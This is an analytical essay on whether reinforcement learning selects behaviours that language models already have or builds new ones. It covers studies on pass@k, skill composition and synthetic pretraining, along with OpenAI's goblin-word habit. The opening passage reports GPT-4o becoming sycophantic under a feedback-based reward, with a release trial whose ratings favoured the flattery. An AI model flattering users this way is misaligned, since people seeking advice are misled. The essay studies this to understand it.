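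Two details suggest selection. First, if the primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, the tendency must have existed before the update or been easy to produce, and OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Second, OpenAI's first remedy was to edit the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it said was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. If the edit worked as intended, the more balanced behaviour was still available in the new weights. But OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy before the update, after it or after the edit, so outsiders cannot measure how much sycophancy changed or how much of that change the prompt reversed.

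OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model generally did well on evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to release it based on their response. That trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward used the same kind of feedback, so a model trained on it should get good ratings.

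OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. Its alignment blog also describes a search for faults that nobody thought to test for. Where users' settings allow it, reasoning models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour could have caused this. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine, not as a training reward, which would risk repeating the mistake.

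### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the origin of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. These mentions started increasing with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After that release, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew further with GPT-5.4.

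The first clue was a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts from the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended to reward these words, but they happened to accompany the style that the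 reward favoured, and a policy gradient reinforces whatever correlates with reward.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. We would expect this if training raised the score of these words in every context. For example, doubling the odds of "goblin" everywhere would roughly double both a 2% rate (to about 3.9%) and a 0.025% rate (to about 0.05%). To confine the change to Nerdy conversations, the model would have to learn an extra condition, as it would to give harmful advice only about medicine. Another possible explanation, based on Anthropic's persona selection model, is that rewarding a playful character under one prompt makes the Assistant a little more playful everywhere.

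OpenAI directly measured how often the models used the words and how the reward scored them, but it inferred that the reward caused the increase. It did not report a training run that differed only in leaving out the Nerdy reward. It also gave neither the number of rewarded rollouts nor the average difference in score, so outsiders can't calculate how many bits were involved. The case for selection is still fairly strong, because the models already knew the words and sometimes used them in metaphors, so the reward only had to make an existing habit more common. The change was also small compared with sycophancy, which can alter the advice itself, since an occasional "little goblin" leaves most of an answer as it was.

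The habit then spread through supervised fine-tuning as well as through rewards. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as fine-tuning examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs containing the habit become training examples and make it more common still. In the same data, "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also habitual words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

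OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. This fits OpenAI's account of the feedback loop, although the two models also differed in many other ways.

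OpenAI resorted to a prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt told the model twice not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

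## Evidence that sparse rewards can build new behaviour

In the deployed cases, the models could probably already produce the behaviour that prompts or training brought out. To look for abilities that rewards added, researchers give pretrained models many attempts at each problem, or train models on artificial tasks where they know exactly what the model has seen.

### The pass@k test

The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

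1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more common, the trained model should do better with one attempt, but the pretrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. If training has made new problems solvable, the trained model should keep its lead.

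In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they used outcome rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
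|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the test problems had nearly tripled, but with 256 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer of them than before training. Models with up to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a pretrained Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those.

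The trained model fails on some problems that the pretrained model could solve, possibly because training favours the approach that usually works, even on problems that need a rarer one. Making the trained model's sampling random enough for its output to be as varied as the pretrained model's recovered only a little of the lost ability.

By contrast, imitation training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every value of k. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model scored well above the original throughout. We would expect this from the number of bits in a written solution, which can contain a method that the student would never have tried. The result also shows that the pass@k test can detect a gain in ability.

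### Lucky guesses and long solutions

At large k, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the pretrained model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the AIME, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without written reasoning. Of the remaining problems, the model had solved seven hard ones. One case was ambiguous, and the model had a valid solution for five of the other six.

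Judging solutions by eye is difficult, though. One solution that the paper prints as correct gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The model's method was sound, but it needed some luck to reach the right answer, because the two errors cancel out. The coding results are more reliable, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by chance.

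Failure on the test is also hard to interpret. Since a model gives almost every text some probability, pass@k approaches 100% on practically any problem if k is large enough. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use practical values of k, such as 128 and 1,024. But training can sample far more than that, and DeepSeek's run included 5.3 million attempts. If a useful mode appeared once in 100,000 attempts, the run would produce about 50 examples of it, while 1,024 attempts at a single problem would usually produce none.

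Long solutions can make a modest improvement look like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail at pass@1024, which allows 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem in 13% of attempts and succeed at pass@16 89% of the time, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

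Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the pretrained model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of each token, and found that these solutions resembled those the pretrained model tended to write. But an average can hide a few rare decisions. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains five tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Those five tokens make the solution 10¹⁵ times less likely than if they were certain, but they raise its perplexity by only 3.5%. The measurement also covered only two problems.

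### Tasks that start near zero

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *ProRL* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues that it does. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* claims that prolonged reward training can let a model solve some problems that the pretrained model could not, even with extensive sampling. *ProRL*'s gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks where pretrained models do badly, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025).

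This is evidence against the strongest form of the selection claim, but a long run can also find rarer modes that the model already had. More training gives a rare mode more chances to become dominant, as in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle game. It also supplies more verdicts, which raises the limit on novelty. To tell a new mode from a very rare one, researchers need to look at how the model solves the problems as well as how many it solves.

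*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward training improved a model on tasks it almost always failed at first. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly sorted a list of words alphabetically in 1.3% of cases. Worked examples in the prompt raised this to 8.7%, and 500 steps of reward training raised it to 53.3%. Training also raised its accuracy at spelling words backwards from 4.3% to 51.0%, while examples in the prompt did not help.

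If these abilities were latent, the examples should have helped more. But sorting up to ten words takes many small decisions, so much of the gain could come from making each one more reliably. The model also succeeded in 1.3% of cases, so sampling could produce successes for rewards to reinforce.

The researchers also studied Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. A Qwen model with extra pretraining on Q solved none of the test problems. Ordinary reward training raised its score to 5.0%, mainly by teaching it to write valid code. They then repeated the training, but put two example programs in half of the prompts at first and gradually reduced that share to zero. The resulting model solved 26.3% of the problems without examples in the prompt.

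The model gained an ability that examples alone did not bring out. Before training, it solved only 0.4% of the problems when given examples. But the example bank also provided information besides the rewards. If each of its 50 programs had 150 tokens, at three bits per token, the bank would contain about 22,500 bits about how to write Q. The reward for Q also gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, so it was less sparse than a pass-or-fail reward.

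### Composing known skills

Combining skills is the hardest case for the selection claim, because a short instruction can give a model a huge number of abilities it has never shown. With 25 functions that each change a piece of text, there are 625 ways to apply two in a row and nearly ten million ways to apply five. The instruction "apply the inner function first, then apply the outer function to its result" covers all of them in about 14 tokens, or at most about 220 bits. The change in a model that learned to follow it would therefore involve little novelty, even if the model could not solve any combined problems before.

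Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 such functions, including ones that remove vowels or sort letters, and gave each a meaningless name, such as func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own correct solutions to single-function problems, so that it learned what each function did. Then they hid the definitions and rewarded correct answers to problems with two nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used combinations of functions that were not used in the reward training.

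Accuracy on three-function problems rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%, although the model had received no rewards for problems with more than two functions. Rewarding the model only for single functions left its accuracy on three-function problems close to zero. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the starting model repeatedly on its own correct solutions to two-function problems, it reached only 15% on new two-function problems, compared with 64% after reward training.

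On five-function problems, the trained model's pass@k lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024, the opposite of the pattern for ordinary mathematics. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as k grew. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because Yue's tests mostly contained problems that pretrained models could already solve. If so, too few problems needed a newly learned skill to affect the average.

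The model's mistakes changed as well. Before the reward training, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting, and more than a third from misunderstanding it. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and most of its failures came from applying a single function wrongly. Reward training had taught it to combine functions more often and more successfully.

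The model made 16 attempts at each of 50,000 problems, so each pass through the problems supplied up to 800,000 bits, thousands of times more than the instruction needs.

Composition may not have been new to the model. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested functions. Before the reward training, Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, the rewards partly restored a habit that fine-tuning had suppressed. Researchers could check this by giving the original Llama the function definitions and asking it to apply nested functions, or by telling the fine-tuned model to work from the inside out.

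The improvement carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the experiments on reasoning habits. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on basic Countdown skills as well as the text functions. Reward training on nested text functions then raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. This suggests training strengthened a general habit of working through the parts of a problem. That habit could be newly learned or restored.

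### When composition fails

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result on chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. After fine-tuning on some two-part chains, reward training on chains of three to five parts improved the model's performance on them. When the fine-tuning data contained no chains, the same reward training brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. Chain length may explain why this differs from the result of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded chains of two, which their model probably solved often enough to learn from. A model that never combines skills would almost always fail on chains of three to five and earn no rewards.

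The training problems also have to require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. An outcome reward gives a model no incentive to learn to combine skills if it can get the full reward without doing so.

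*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to ordinary reasoning problems by joining them in pairs, so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% instead of 40.3%, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4% instead of 58.5%. The models without this training already solved many of the chains, so the improvement looks more like greater reliability than a new mode.

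*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of a model's answers to Countdown puzzles. After reward training, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used arrangements of operations that training had not included. It learned balanced formulas such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and it continued to struggle when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)). This may be because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "a −" before it has worked out the rest. The new arrangements were new combinations of smaller calculations that the model already knew.

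### Models with known pretraining

Researchers can rule out that a skill was hidden in the pretraining data by writing all of that data themselves. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used rewards to train copies of the model on problems of different lengths. They counted a test answer as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

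On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved pass@1 but not pass@128, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewards extend a model's ability when the problems are at the edge of what it can do.

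This is stronger evidence than the gains on public benchmarks, because we know that the pretraining data didn't contain any of the longer problems. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from performing familiar steps more reliably. The pretrained model had learned all the individual operations, and a small improvement at each would have a large effect over 15 to 20 of them.

They also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second story setting. The model saw problems with up to 20 operations in the first setting, but only the simplest problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, later reward training failed to carry the longer reasoning over to it. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it succeeded even on the hardest problems. A model must learn a setting's vocabulary and conventions from data, as it would a language's, but the instruction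 to reason the same way in both settings is short.

Abdulsalam and colleagues went further and checked every step their model wrote. They invented rules for shortening strings of letters. For example, a rule might turn "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". They pretrained a small model from scratch on sequences in which each step applied one rule, forwards or backwards. The model then had to reduce a string to one target letter. It received a reward if it ended with the right letter and wrote its steps in the right format, even if some steps broke the rules.

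The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule per step. The pretrained model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups and solved none of them. After training, it could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. It did so by merging steps into "macros", such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Macros became more common after about 5,000 training updates and overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had also used earlier in training.

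This is the best evidence so far that a pass-or-fail reward can build a procedure. The model could not have succeeded just by taking single-rule steps more reliably, because those steps did not fit within the limit. The pretraining data contained no macros, but the macros are not very novel, because each one follows from rules the model already knew.

However, models whose pretraining data rarely showed several shortening steps in a row did not reliably develop macros. One control model also did poorly. Shortening steps were about as common in its pretraining data as in a successful run's, but they came in a row less often. Rewards could turn sequences of steps into macros only if the model had learned to produce such sequences during pretraining.

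The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, using logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with unfamiliar tokens and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved larger ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 57 of 160 larger circuits in 16 attempts, and each solution used at least one valid macro. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to "X", which neither stage of training had demonstrated or required. It used this simplification correctly in seven of nine circuits.

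The circuit result is less conclusive about whether training built new behaviour. Qwen3-4B had probably seen the laws of logic in pretraining, even though the gates had new names. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on one step at a time may have discouraged shortcuts that the model could otherwise have taken. The model might also have solved the larger circuits with single steps if it had been allowed to write more. Training added a shorter procedure, but not necessarily the ability to find the answer.

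### Building by repeated selection

A policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples, so every shortcut it reinforces must first appear by chance. But rewards can still build behaviour that the pretrained model would almost never produce, if they reinforce its parts in stages. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts, and the pretrained model uses each of them correctly once in 1,000 attempts. If these chances are independent, it will use all three together about once in a billion attempts. But if each shortcut is rewarded separately on easier problems, a few thousand attempts are enough to find examples of all three. Once training has made each shortcut common, the model will often use them together.

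At each stage, training selects something the model can already do. The result is still a new mode, because no practical amount of sampling from the pretrained model would have found it. The change also has low novelty, because specifying the three shortcuts takes only about 30 bits. This staged learning would explain why Zhang and colleagues found that the difficulty of the training problems matters so much. Problems slightly beyond the model's ability provide the intermediate stages, while much harder ones provide no rewards to start from.

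Failed attempts help to keep this process on course. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked faster at first but then levelled off. That method also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Fine-tuning on the successes teaches the model to use the shortcut half the time. A policy gradient compares the two groups, and its push on the shortcut is proportional to

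2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25.

It therefore makes the shortcut less common, even though the shortcut sometimes appears in a successful attempt. Fine-tuning only on successes discards this information.

Staged selection has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reward training, they passed all the tests on 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills in new ways, up from almost none. But they still scored near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* also found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a new strategy. Such problems may have no easier version that rewards part of the solution. These 2025 results come from particular training runs, so they do not show that longer training or better intermediate problems would also fail.

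Yue and colleagues suggest that models might discover more by acting repeatedly in an environment than by receiving one reward per attempt. A software agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, which gives it many chances to find intermediate steps. But error messages and other tool outputs also give the agent information, so if it learned something new, it would be hard to tell how much came from the reward.

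### New results and new modes

A model can produce a result that is new to the world by using behaviour it already had. When a calculator multiplies two 30-digit numbers, it probably gives an answer nobody has seen before, but it uses the same procedure as always. Similarly, a model can combine familiar kinds of reasoning to prove something that no one has proved.

The clearest example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent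 programs had checked it.

The length of the proof is a poor measure of how many bits of new information it contains. A program could try every possible Lean file in order of length until it found one that proved the hypothesis. That program would be short, since it needs only the statement, a proof checker and a loop, but it would take far too long to run. AlphaZero likewise has a short description but needs a lot of computation. Claude's weights didn't need to contain the proof either, because the model could work it out during use, with guidance from Alpöge.

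The proof also doesn't show whether training had given Claude a new way of reasoning. Most of its 17 million lines could come from familiar activities, such as proposing a lemma, trying to prove it and correcting mistakes. Claude had found an earlier result while working on the hypothesis, and Anthropic described that result as a sign that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. This description fits new combinations of known methods better than a new kind of mathematics, but it isn't about the proof itself.

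A fairer test would give the pretrained version of the same model the same tools, guidance and computing time. If it also found a proof, reward training could not have been essential. If it failed, the reason could still be a slightly higher error rate per step, which would greatly lower its chance of completing a proof this long.
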